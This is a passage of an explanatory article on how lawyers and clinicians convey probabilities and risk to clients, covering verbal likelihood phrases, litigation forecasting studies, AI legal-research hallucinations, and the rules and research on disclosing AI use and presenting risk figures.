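A neuroscientist at University College London helped to analyze the responses, but no academic account of the data seems to exist. The "advice receivers" were all the respondents who weren't solicitors or barristers, and people who choose to answer such a survey may not be typical clients. They also saw the phrases on their own, and the rest of a lawyer's letter might have made the meaning clearer.

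Lawyers disagree with one another too. In the same survey, solicitors gave higher figures than barristers for all ten phrases, by six percentage points on average (Rothkopf, 2019, *Solicitors More Confident than Barristers*). The largest gap was for "serious possibility", which solicitors put at 54% and barristers at 41%. In England, a client often hears a barrister's opinion through a solicitor, so the probability a phrase conveys could rise twice before the client acts on it.

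Karageorgis, in *How Likely is 'Likely'?*, describes tests in which some lawyers took "it is very likely we will win" to mean 60–75% and others 85–100%. On several occasions, two lawyers who differed this way were partners in the same firm and often worked together. Karageorgis gives no sample size and is a director of a company that sells software for valuing disputes.

### The price of a misheard phrase

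Suppose a claimant will gain £500,000 by winning a case and lose £100,000 by losing it. If p is the chance of winning, the average value of going to court is:

£500,000 × p − £100,000 × (1 − p)

The lawyer writes that the claim has "good prospects", meaning a 55% chance of success, and the client takes this to mean 73%. Rothkopf uses these figures to illustrate a possible misunderstanding, and they are not the averages for advisers and clients. The claim is worth £230,000 at 55% and £338,000 at 73%.

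The other side now offers £280,000. By the lawyer's estimate, the offer is worth £50,000 more than going to court, but the client thinks it is worth £58,000 less and may refuse it. The client would then face a 45% chance of losing £100,000 without knowing the risk was that high. A company with hundreds of claims might care only about the average result, which the lawyer puts at £230,000 for this claim. Someone with a single claim may prefer a certain sum even if it is somewhat lower than that, so refusing £280,000 would be a bigger mistake for them.

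Perhaps nobody will ever discover the misunderstanding. If the lawyer's estimate is right, the client has a 55% chance of winning, and a win would make refusing the offer look like good judgment.

Applying Fore's scale to the same claim shows how much a phrase can leave open even when the client knows its definition.

| Phrase | Chance of winning | Average value of going to court |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90–100% | £440,000 to £500,000 |
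| Very likely | 75–90% | £350,000 to £440,000 |
| Likely | 60–75% | £260,000 to £350,000 |
| More likely than not | 50–60% | £200,000 to £260,000 |
| Unlikely | 20–50% | £20,000 to £200,000 |
| Very unlikely | 10–20% | −£40,000 to £20,000 |
| Almost no chance | 0–10% | −£100,000 to −£40,000 |

A client who hears that success is "unlikely" can't tell whether to accept an offer of £100,000. They might also drop the claim, although on average it is worth pursuing if the chance of winning is above one in six. A narrower range, such as "40–45%", would help them much more.

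### How well lawyers forecast

A clear percentage helps the client only if the lawyer's forecast is reasonably accurate. Studies that Fore cites suggest that lawyers tend to be too optimistic about the side they represent. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) also cites research finding that lawyers' assessments of their own cases are often poorly calibrated, and that parties who reject settlement offers frequently do worse at trial.

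Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, surveyed people at hearings in Mexico City's labor court, where most cases involve dismissed workers suing for severance pay. They compared people's expectations with a statistical model built from past cases. In the first phase of the study, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while the model predicted 41%. Employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68% on average. The two sides' estimates add up to 147%, so at least one side was too confident.

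The workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers, so hearing the lawyer's honest opinion would not have corrected a typical worker's expectations. Any information the lawyers had that the model lacked can't explain why both sides expected to win so often. Some lawyers may have exaggerated their confidence to the researchers because they were about to negotiate.

An overconfident forecast and a misunderstood phrase can add up. If the true chance of winning the £500,000 is 45%, the claim is worth £170,000. If the lawyer thinks the chance is 55% and the client takes the lawyer's words to mean 73%, the claim looks to the client to be worth about twice that.

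How a lawyer describes a case can also change the forecast. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which lawyers gave a higher probability to possibilities described in greater detail. For example, "the claim could fail because it is too late, because the contract excludes it or because the judge doesn't believe the witness" can make failure seem more likely than "the claim could fail", even though the shorter description already covers every way of losing.

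According to the published summary, clients were also more likely to reject an offer after a lawyer detailed how they might win, and tended to accept one after hearing how they might lose. But the settlement experiment tested which decisions lawyers endorsed, so it is better evidence about lawyers' recommendations than about clients' choices.

AI could make this bias worse. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for every argument in the client's favor will get a long, detailed list, and may become more confident even though nothing about the case has changed. Asking for an equally detailed list of ways the client could lose might help.

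### Predictions that lawyers seem not to have passed on

An AI forecast could correct an overconfident lawyer if it were accurate enough. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* tested forecasts of whether civil cases in American state and federal courts would end in a win, a loss or a settlement, based on documents filed before the cases ended. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome.

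When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was nearly always right, but it gave a probability that high for only about one document in 20. If a lawyer tells a client "the software predicts a win" and leaves out the probability, the client can't tell whether the prediction is one of the few that are almost certain or one of the many that are only somewhat better than a guess.

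The Mexico City study is the most direct test of whether such predictions reach clients. In its first two phases, in 2016 and early 2017, it worked like this:

1. The researchers used thousands of concluded cases to build models that predicted how a case would end and how much the worker would collect.
2. They randomly chose which ongoing cases would get a prediction.
3. At the hearing, they gave the prediction to whoever had come, and explained that it was an average that might not fit the individual case.

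The lawyers attended almost every hearing, but the workers came to only 18% of them. So in most cases, a worker could learn of the prediction only from the lawyer.

In the first phase, the predictions raised settlements on the day of the hearing by 75%, and the effect in the second phase was similar. But they had an effect only when the worker was present. When the researchers checked the court records about 42 months later, the predictions still had not increased settlements in the other cases, as they should have if the lawyers had only needed to speak to their clients before settling. Sadka and colleagues conclude that this "suggests that lawyers do not convey the information to their clients". They also report in the published version of the study that the predictions worked only when workers received them directly.

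Lawyers had reasons not to mention the predictions to their clients. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker collected. A lawyer with many cases can wait years for a large award in one of them, while a dismissed worker with one case and no wages may need a smaller sum now. The predictions generally left workers better off, so workers whose lawyers didn't mention them probably lost something of value.

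The loss could have been large because the workers knew so little to begin with. Only 27% knew how many days' pay they were legally entitled to, and many didn't know what they were suing for. More than half of the workers who had won a judgment had been unable to collect any money, so even an accurate prediction that they would win could have misled workers who expected to be paid.

The researchers did not record what lawyers told their clients, so a lawyer who mentioned the prediction and then argued against it could look the same in the settlement figures as one who never mentioned it. Workers also chose whether to attend, and those who came may have been more open to settling. But in a third phase, the researchers gave predictions directly to dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer, and this also increased settlements.

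### Errors in AI legal research

Lawyers use AI research tools to find past cases and rules that support their advice. Many of these tools search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find. Some companies promised that this would eliminate invented material, known as hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two major legal research companies, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

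A busy lawyer could easily miss some of the errors. Lexis+ AI applied a legal test from a real Supreme Court abortion decision that the Court had since overruled. A lawyer who checked only that the decision existed could have given the client outdated advice.

These figures are out of date, because the researchers compared the tools with GPT-4 and the companies have since changed their products. No newer public test seems to compare the current tools in the same way. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still relied on the 17–33% range and cited a 2026 federal appeals case as another example of the problem.

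Court records show that lawyers using specialist AI tools still submit invented cases. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material. Its entries for late April 2026 include lawyers' filings linked to LexisNexis tools and to CoCounsel, another AI product for lawyers. One filing, in New York, cited seven cases that didn't exist. These entries can't show how often the tools make mistakes.

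They complicate the case for buying a specialist tool as protection. In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, Smyth (2026) argues that AI tools connected to legal databases differ greatly from general chatbots. Smyth is general counsel of LexisNexis, whose own products appear in the database.

### Warnings and invented cases

Lawyers have had plenty of warning. In June 2023, in a widely publicized case, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases ChatGPT had made up. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, and the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on the subject that July. Yet the database contained 712 decisions by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*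 (2025).

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the count had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline and doesn't consider the problem a major one. The third-quarter figure is still about four cases a day, though nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many filings involved AI.

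Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves without a lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 American cases up to October 2025 that did involve lawyers. Of the firms in those cases, 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers in such practices may have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work.

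The warnings may have prevented many errors that nobody could count, but they did not stop lawyers from passing on invented cases. This is worrying because an invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch. A lawyer who doesn't check that a case exists probably won't read it closely enough to notice that the AI left out an exception.

A lawyer may also use AI unintentionally. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

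Correcting the obvious errors in an AI output can leave harmful ones in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the other side complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. If the lawyer had sent the corrected version to a client instead, the client would have had little reason to doubt it.

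These mistakes can harm clients. Smyth describes an Alabama family who lost a dispute over a trust after their lawyer cited nonexistent cases and the state's Supreme Court dismissed their appeal. In several cases in the database, courts ordered lawyers to send the decision to their clients, who might not otherwise have learned what went wrong.

### Advice given in private

These errors come to light in court because someone has a reason to look for them. The opposing lawyer wants to find faults in a filing, the judge may look up the cases, and the court publishes its decision. Advice to a client usually has none of these checks. It is confidential, so the other side never sees it, and most clients can't judge the legal reasoning.

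Suppose a lawyer relies on an AI answer that gives the wrong deadline and tells a client that it is too late to sue. The client drops the claim, so no judge considers it and no database records the error. Errors that persuade people not to go to court are therefore especially likely to stay hidden. A count of court decisions also leaves out the errors that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't measure how good lawyers are at catching them.

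Studies of AI-written legal advice have mostly left out the lawyer who would pass it on. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), members of the public read short pieces of advice written by a language model or by lawyers. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. The study suggests that lawyers often hedge, present both sides and warn against certainty, partly because they can lose their license or face a negligence claim.

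A lawyer who adds missing caveats to an AI draft might therefore make a client less willing to follow the advice, even though it is now more accurate. The experiments can't confirm this, because the lawyers' and the model's answers also differed in length and complexity. Lawyers also don't normally give advice in a single paragraph.

AI could also change the meaning of a lawyer's own forecast. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which language models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it applied to. If a lawyer's notes say that a claim is "likely" to succeed and an AI converts this to a percentage in a letter to the client, the figure may partly reflect the model's opinion of the case. The lawyer might approve it because 75% is a reasonable reading of "likely", even if they meant 60%. For the claimant who could win £500,000, those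 15 points would add £90,000 to the claim's apparent value.

No study seems to have tracked what happens to AI-drafted legal advice when a lawyer passes it on to a client. The Mexico City experiment tested statistical predictions, before today's chatbots existed, and used whether cases settled as indirect evidence of what lawyers had told their clients. A law firm could compare its AI drafts with the letters its lawyers sent, but it would still have to ask clients what they thought their chances were.

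## What clients are told about the AI's part

A client who hears "your chances are about 55%" will naturally take this as the lawyer's own opinion. If the figure came from an AI tool, the client might want to know how often the tool is right, what kinds of cases its developers tested it on and what it leaves out, but they can't ask if they don't know about the tool.

The 84-year-old has the same problem. If the doctor says "I'd put your risk at about 30%", the patient might sensibly ask how many similar patients the doctor has treated. The answer would do little to help the patient judge the figure, which came from a tool that its developers tested on few people over 80. If the patient then sees a second doctor, who uses the same tool and also says 30%, the patient will think that two experts agree, when both have repeated a single estimate.

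### When lawyers must mention AI

Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers do not have to disclose every use of the technology, but they must say whether they used it if a client asks. They also need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that might later reveal it to others.

The important rule for predictions is that a lawyer must consult the client about an AI tool "when its output will influence a significant decision in the representation". One of the opinion's examples is a lawyer who relies on AI to evaluate how a lawsuit might end. The opinion's reasoning is that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool.

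So an American lawyer who got the 55% from a chatbot would have to discuss this with the client before advising them to refuse a settlement. It's less clear what happens if the lawyer had already estimated 55% and the chatbot then gave the same figure, since the lawyer could argue that the output had no influence. The opinion is only guidance, because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers. It covers generative AI and doesn't directly address conventional statistical models like the one in the Mexico City study, although lawyers still have a general duty to explain matters to clients.

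### California's notice to patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030 regulates AI-written messages to patients and took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the National Law Review. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)* reproduces the text. When a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

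The law also exempts any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Most of the AI-drafted replies described earlier would be exempt, because a professional opens each one before sending it. A doctor who reads a draft and sends it unchanged doesn't have to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

The exemption makes the notice more informative. A notice on every message would be a generic disclaimer, but with the exemption, it usually means that no licensed professional has checked the message. Patients would have to know about the exemption to realize this, though, because the law only requires the notice to state that AI generated the message. A patient who sees no notice can't tell whether the doctor wrote the message or approved an AI draft in five seconds.

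The law was still in force in August 2026, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It does not cover the 84-year-old's 30% risk estimate, because a tool that only calculates risk is not generative AI.

### The European Union's duty to inform

The EU's AI Act has a broader duty, but it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people "that they are subject to the use of the high-risk AI system".

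The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but an amending law signed that July postponed it to December 2, 2027. The law is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The duty to inform people covers only AI systems on a list called Annex III, which includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A benefits agency that used such a system would have to tell applicants, but a charity adviser who looked up a benefits rule with a chatbot probably wouldn't have to tell the client. AI in medical devices is high-risk under a separate list, Annex I, and the requirements for those systems now start in August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The duty to inform doesn't apply to that list. If the 84-year-old's prediction tool counts as a medical device and its use isn't also listed in Annex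 III, the rule would never require anyone to mention it.

Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, goes further. It lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision that seriously affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or rights. The right also applies only to Annex III systems, and only after the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in a chapter that the amendments did not postpone, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

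Some of the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Developers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This rule doesn't help clients when a professional passes on an output, because only the professional interacts with the system.

RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that organizations must also label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless it has human review or editorial control. Human review also removes the need for a notice in California.

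### What a useful explanation would include

Telling someone that they are "subject to" an AI system does not tell them what the system contributed. Ankolekar points out that EU law gives patients grounds to seek an explanation but doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation requires in a clinic.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that how much clinicians explain about an AI should depend on how much it influenced the decision. A spelling aid needs no discussion. Clinicians should disclose an output if they used it as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritize an option, or to decide how urgent the care is. They should then tell the patient what the system added, whether it changed the recommendation, which of its limits matter in this case and how a professional reviewed the result.

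The 84-year-old's doctor could cover all of this in a few sentences: "I used a program that estimated your risk of dying within five years at about 30%, which is the main reason I'm hesitant about surgery. Its developers tested it on few people your age. I've checked that it had the right information about you, but it doesn't account for how hard you find it to get out of a chair."

Di Palma and colleagues based the framework on 21 sources and have not tested it with patients. They cite a 2025 Italian law that recognizes a right to information about the use of AI in healthcare. They believe the law supports explaining that use as part of the consent process, rather than giving a generic notice.

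### What mentioning AI does to trust

Professionals might worry that such an explanation would make clients trust them less. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024. Each participant read about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a colonoscopy or get a psychiatric evaluation. In two of them, chosen at random, a doctor made the recommendation alone. In another two, the doctor had used a risk calculator, and in the last two, AI.

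People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Their willingness to follow the recommendation differed much less. The table shows the size of these effects by applying the survey's odds ratios to someone with an 80% chance of trusting a doctor alone and an 80% chance of following that doctor's advice. It leaves out neutral and undecided answers.

| Source of the recommendation | Chance of trusting it | Chance of following it |
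|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor with a risk calculator | 75% | 82% |
| Doctor with AI | 64% | 79% |

In Rossi and colleagues' study, people said they were slightly less likely to follow the recommendation of a doctor who used AI than that of a doctor who used a risk calculator, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper's discussion says that AI did not change people's stated likelihood of following the recommendation, which fairly describes the comparison with a doctor alone but not the comparison with a doctor who used a risk calculator.

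The survey may exaggerate the loss of trust in doctors. Participants rated statements such as "I trust the doctor and AI to make a recommendation", so someone who trusted the doctor but not the AI might have disagreed. The researchers had also told everyone that risk calculators use simple math and can easily explain their results, while AI can't always explain its predictions. This description was reasonable, but it gave people a reason to prefer the calculator.

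People's preferences didn't match their trust. Between 40% and 54% preferred a doctor with a risk calculator, depending on the condition, and only 18–21% preferred a doctor with AI. The calculator was the most popular choice for every condition except depression, where a doctor alone came slightly ahead. Many people apparently like doctors to use tools, but are wary of tools called "AI". Some of this wariness seems to be based on a misunderstanding. Several participants complained that AI can't account for individual differences, but many predictive models are built to do that.

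The participants came from an online panel and made imaginary decisions. The survey also compared labels rather than explanations. Participants weren't told how well the AI worked or whether its developers had tested it on people like them, so the survey can't show how patients would react to the explanation suggested for the 84-year-old.

### Reasons to stay silent

Even a modest loss of trust gives professionals a reason not to mention AI. Disclosure lets the client question the figure, but it leaves the professional with an awkward conversation and perhaps a more skeptical client. If clients would follow the advice anyway, a professional may also conclude that telling them makes no practical difference.

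Competition gives professionals another reason not to tell clients that they use AI. If two lawyers use the same tool and give equally good advice, but only one tells clients about the tool, that lawyer may look less capable. A rule requiring both to tell clients would remove this disadvantage, but an exemption for AI work that a lawyer has reviewed lets the other lawyer keep quiet.

Professionals could also call a machine-learning model a "risk calculator", a term Rossi and colleagues found people more receptive to. A doctor who does this is not exactly lying. But the study defined a risk calculator as a tool that can easily explain its results, and a patient who understood the term that way would misunderstand many machine-learning models.

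Sometimes professionals have an incentive to tell clients about the AI, as with the community health workers who valued it because it lent authority to their advice. This might lead professionals to mention AI only when it helps persuade the client, as doctors may do with risk scores.

Rossi and colleagues surveyed only patients, so their results don't show whether doctors act on any of these incentives. A loss of trust is a problem only if people come to trust good advice less than it deserves. If the 84-year-old hears that the developers tested the tool on few people over 80 and so trusts the 30% figure less, they understand the figure better.

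### A conversation about AI before surgery

A careful explanation might avoid the loss of trust. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a short conversation about AI with 120 adults waiting for planned surgery at a hospital in Ağrı, Türkiye. The patients' care involved no AI, so the trial tested only the effect of talking about AI.

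Half the patients had a five-to-seven-minute conversation in which a nurse followed a script with five points:

1. AI may support health professionals, but does not replace them.
2. Professionals remain responsible for clinical decisions.
3. Information from AI may be general, probabilistic or uncertain.
4. A professional needs to interpret it in light of the patient's own situation.
5. Patients are welcome to ask about AI, uncertainty, responsibility or their care.

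The script also banned some statements, including that AI decides on care or is always accurate. Three former surgery patients reviewed the materials, and the researchers cut technical and promotional wording in response.

The other patients talked with a nurse about routine preparation for surgery. If they brought up AI, the nurse noted the question and answered it after the final questionnaire. Each of the six nurses held equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, so a particularly comforting nurse could not have given one group an advantage.

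| Average score (possible range) | Conversation about AI | Routine conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before surgery (4–20) | 9.28 | 12.48 |
| Sense of control (8–40) | 25.83 | 22.62 |
| Uncertainty about AI (4–20) | 7.33 | 11.70 |
| Clarity of information (4–20) | 17.20 | 12.80 |
| Trust in the clinical team (4–20) | 16.20 | 12.43 |

The main outcome was anxiety. Adjusted for patients' initial anxiety, the difference between the groups was 2.56 points, more than the two points the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. Anxiety fell by at least two points for 48 of the 60 patients who talked about AI and for one of the other 60.

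That result is suspiciously strong for a few minutes of conversation. The patients knew which conversation they'd had, and they filled in the questionnaires the same day with a research nurse nearby. Some may have given the answers they thought the nurses wanted. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen calculate that a bias of 0.56 points, which they consider entirely plausible, would bring the difference below their two-point threshold. Eliminating the effect would take a bias of 2.56 points, which they consider implausible. They conclude that the effect is probably real but smaller than it looks. Nobody knows whether it lasted beyond that day.

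The higher trust doesn't necessarily contradict Rossi and colleagues' survey, because the two studies asked different things. The survey participants judged recommendations that a doctor had made with AI, while the Turkish patients rated their clinical team after hearing that AI would not replace their doctors. The patients might have reacted differently if a nurse had added that an AI model helped decide they needed the operation.

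### Understanding or reassurance

The patients who talked about AI felt much less uncertain about it, but this doesn't establish that they understood it better. The questions closely followed the script, which the other group had not heard. They also didn't test whether patients' beliefs were correct. A patient who wrongly concluded that AI output must be right because experts check all of it could have scored as well as one who understood AI's limits. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen acknowledge this, and describe the result as lower *felt* uncertainty.

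Simple reassurance could also explain the fall in anxiety. Hearing that qualified professionals are responsible for every decision might calm anyone, while it's not obvious why learning about AI would calm people before operations that don't involve it. A third group that heard only the reassurance, with no mention of AI, would have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers also checked whether clearer information or greater trust accounted for the lower anxiety, and found no clear evidence that either did.

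A good explanation should sometimes make a client less certain, as the caveat about age should make the 84-year-old. A hospital that judged its explanations by how certain patients felt afterwards would count such an explanation as a failure. A better test would show patients an actual output, then ask them what it means, who it might not suit and who has checked it.

Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn that clear communication may create trust that institutions have not earned. A hospital can truthfully reassure patients that "your care team remains responsible" whether its doctors check AI outputs carefully or barely look at them.

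### The argument that checking is enough

Many professionals would say that clients don't need to know AI was used if a professional has checked the content and takes responsibility for it. Doctors consult textbooks and colleagues without listing them all for the patient. A client pays for the professional's judgment and can complain or sue if it is poor. On this view, a notice about AI adds nothing useful and may put people off good advice.

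This argument works well for statements that a professional can verify. If an AI draft gives the maximum dose of a drug and the doctor confirms it in an official reference, it no longer matters where the sentence came from. But the doctor has to actually check, and reading the draft is not enough. In a simulation, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Checking can also fail when the AI is consistently wrong. The legislator who introduced a California bill on AI in healthcare, quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% with help from a systematically biased model.

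That bill would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgment when they use AI. An earlier version would also have required steps to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on an AI tool's output, but legislators removed that requirement in July 2026. The bill was still pending in August 2026.

The argument is much weaker for predictions, because a professional often can't verify them. The doctor can confirm that the tool had the right age and diagnosis, but can't tell by examining the 84-year-old whether the risk is 30% rather than 20% or 45%. The main reason to believe the figure is how well the tool performed on similar patients. If the doctor presents the figure as a personal judgment, the patient can't ask about that evidence, and the doctor's willingness to take responsibility doesn't replace it.

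## Which formats for risk figures clients understand

Few studies have tested how best to explain a predictive model's results to patients. Walsh and colleagues found ten, which were too different to combine, and concluded that no best practice had emerged. In one, 95 people with type 2 diabetes estimated their risk of heart disease or stroke at 2 to 30 times the calculated figures.

Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, also found very little direct evidence on how pregnant patients interpret AI risk labels. The best evidence on formats therefore comes from medicine leaflets, news stories and invented scenarios, none of which involved an AI output.

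### Adding numbers to words

An experiment on personalized risks comes closest to the AI case. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) asked 141 Dutch people who had had cancer to imagine having colon cancer and considering chemotherapy. Participants read about four possible side effects and estimated their own probability of each. Half saw the risks in words alone, and half saw words with a number.

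| What people read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| "Common" | 67.5% |
| "Common", 10 out of 100 | 33.6% |
| "Very common" | 74.9% |
| "Very common", 40 out of 100 | 53.7% |

The numbers brought estimates much closer to the stated risks, but people still guessed too high. Some of this overestimation may have been sensible, because participants were estimating their own chances rather than the average patient's, and most had already experienced fatigue, one of the four side effects.

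Two of the four risks referred to people of the reader's own sex and age with the same cancer. When people saw only words, this tailoring raised the average estimate for "common" from 65% to 70% and made the risk feel less uncertain. When they also saw numbers, tailoring made no significant difference to their estimates or to how uncertain the risk felt. An AI tool that calculates a personal risk but displays only a label could therefore mislead patients more than an ordinary leaflet that uses the same word.

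*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials of medicine leaflets. Readers who saw the word "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher on average than readers who saw a number. For "rare", the gap was 10 points. People who saw numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the medicine. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins. They estimated the risk of a side effect at 18% on average when it was described as "rare", and at 2.1% when they saw the equivalent number.

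These leaflet trials tested the European Commission's vocabulary, which is so far from everyday usage that the results exaggerate how much words mislead. A doctor who called a 60% risk "common" would mislead patients less. Even among readers who had seen a number, only 9–50% gave the correct probability afterwards in the trials that reported this.

It is less clear whether adding a word to the number helps. Mandel and Irwin found that it didn't improve readers' estimates. In one trial reviewed by Büchter and colleagues, a word seemed to weaken the effect of the number beside it, though this finding came only from an exploratory analysis. A doctor probably loses nothing by saying "10 out of 100" and leaving out "common".

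### Percentages and counts of people

The evidence doesn't settle whether people understand a single risk better as a percentage or as a count such as "30 out of 100 people like you", though advice on explaining risk often favors counts. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 99 articles comparing ways of presenting one health risk to the public. The study they rated most credible on this question found that people identified percentages more accurately than counts. Of three other studies, one slightly favored counts, one favored percentages and one found no difference.

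Part of the disagreement is about what a natural frequency is. Many people use the term for any risk stated as a count of people. Ancker and colleagues reserve it for a set of counts taken from the same group, as in the earlier example, where nine of the 98 people an AI model flagged were ill. Someone who gets the same facts as percentages (1%, 90% and 9%) has to combine figures that describe three different groups. Writing "30 out of 100" instead of "30%" doesn't spare the reader a calculation like that, so there is less reason to expect it to be easier to understand.

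In experiments with test results, people did better with counts, or frequencies, than with other formats. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of people solved such a problem with frequencies and 14% with probabilities. When the figures didn't match the participants' experience, the shares fell to 9% and 2%. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025) compared natural frequencies with odds and likelihood ratios among 329 medical and psychology students. The students got 36% of answers right with natural frequencies and 22% with odds and likelihood ratios, but natural frequencies had no clear advantage among the psychology students alone.

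Most people got the answer wrong even with the better format. A client who has just had a worrying result shouldn't have to work out the answer, because the professional can give it.

Counts also help clients compare two risks, provided both are out of the same number. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X" figures. For example, the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 25 is easier to see when they are written as 5 in 100 and 4 in 100.

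Another drawback of "1 in X" is that it can make a risk seem larger. According to Pighin (2023), people in hypothetical scenarios tend to think a risk of "1 in 200" is larger than one of "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. Other frequency formats can have a similar effect. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who saw only a number rated frequencies as riskier than the equivalent percentages. When people also saw comparison figures for different ages, this difference remained only for a risk of 1%. Comparisons seem to make people's judgments depend less on the format.

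### Why "double the risk" misleads

An *absolute risk* is the chance that something will happen. A *relative risk* is one absolute risk divided by another, so it doesn't show how large either one is. "Double the risk" can mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 20% to 40%.

| Risk before | Risk after | Extra people affected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 50 |
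| 200 in 1,000 | 400 in 1,000 | 200 |

Someone who hears only "double" has to guess which row applies. If they hear both absolute risks, they can work out the ratio and the number of extra people affected, so frightening or reassuring wording is less likely to mislead them.

Büchter and colleagues describe a 1995 case in Britain in which media reports and letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase in risk was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women.

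In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested the two formats on a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. Some readers saw that eating more mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. Others saw that about 9 in 100 people who ate the most mushrooms were diagnosed with the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who ate the fewest. In all, 1,093 readers completed the survey.

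When 189 readers of the relative version were asked to estimate the two absolute risks, their median guesses were 9 and 17 in 100, very close to the actual figures. But individual readers were typically off by 6 points for the lower risk and 11 for the higher one. Among 313 readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to remember them, the median error was zero for both. That was an easier task, so the gap mostly reflects information that the relative version left out. But a client given only the relative version lacks the same information and has only their own guess to rely on.

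Readers found the absolute version no less interesting and no harder to understand. About 80% of the participants had a degree, so the general public might make larger errors.

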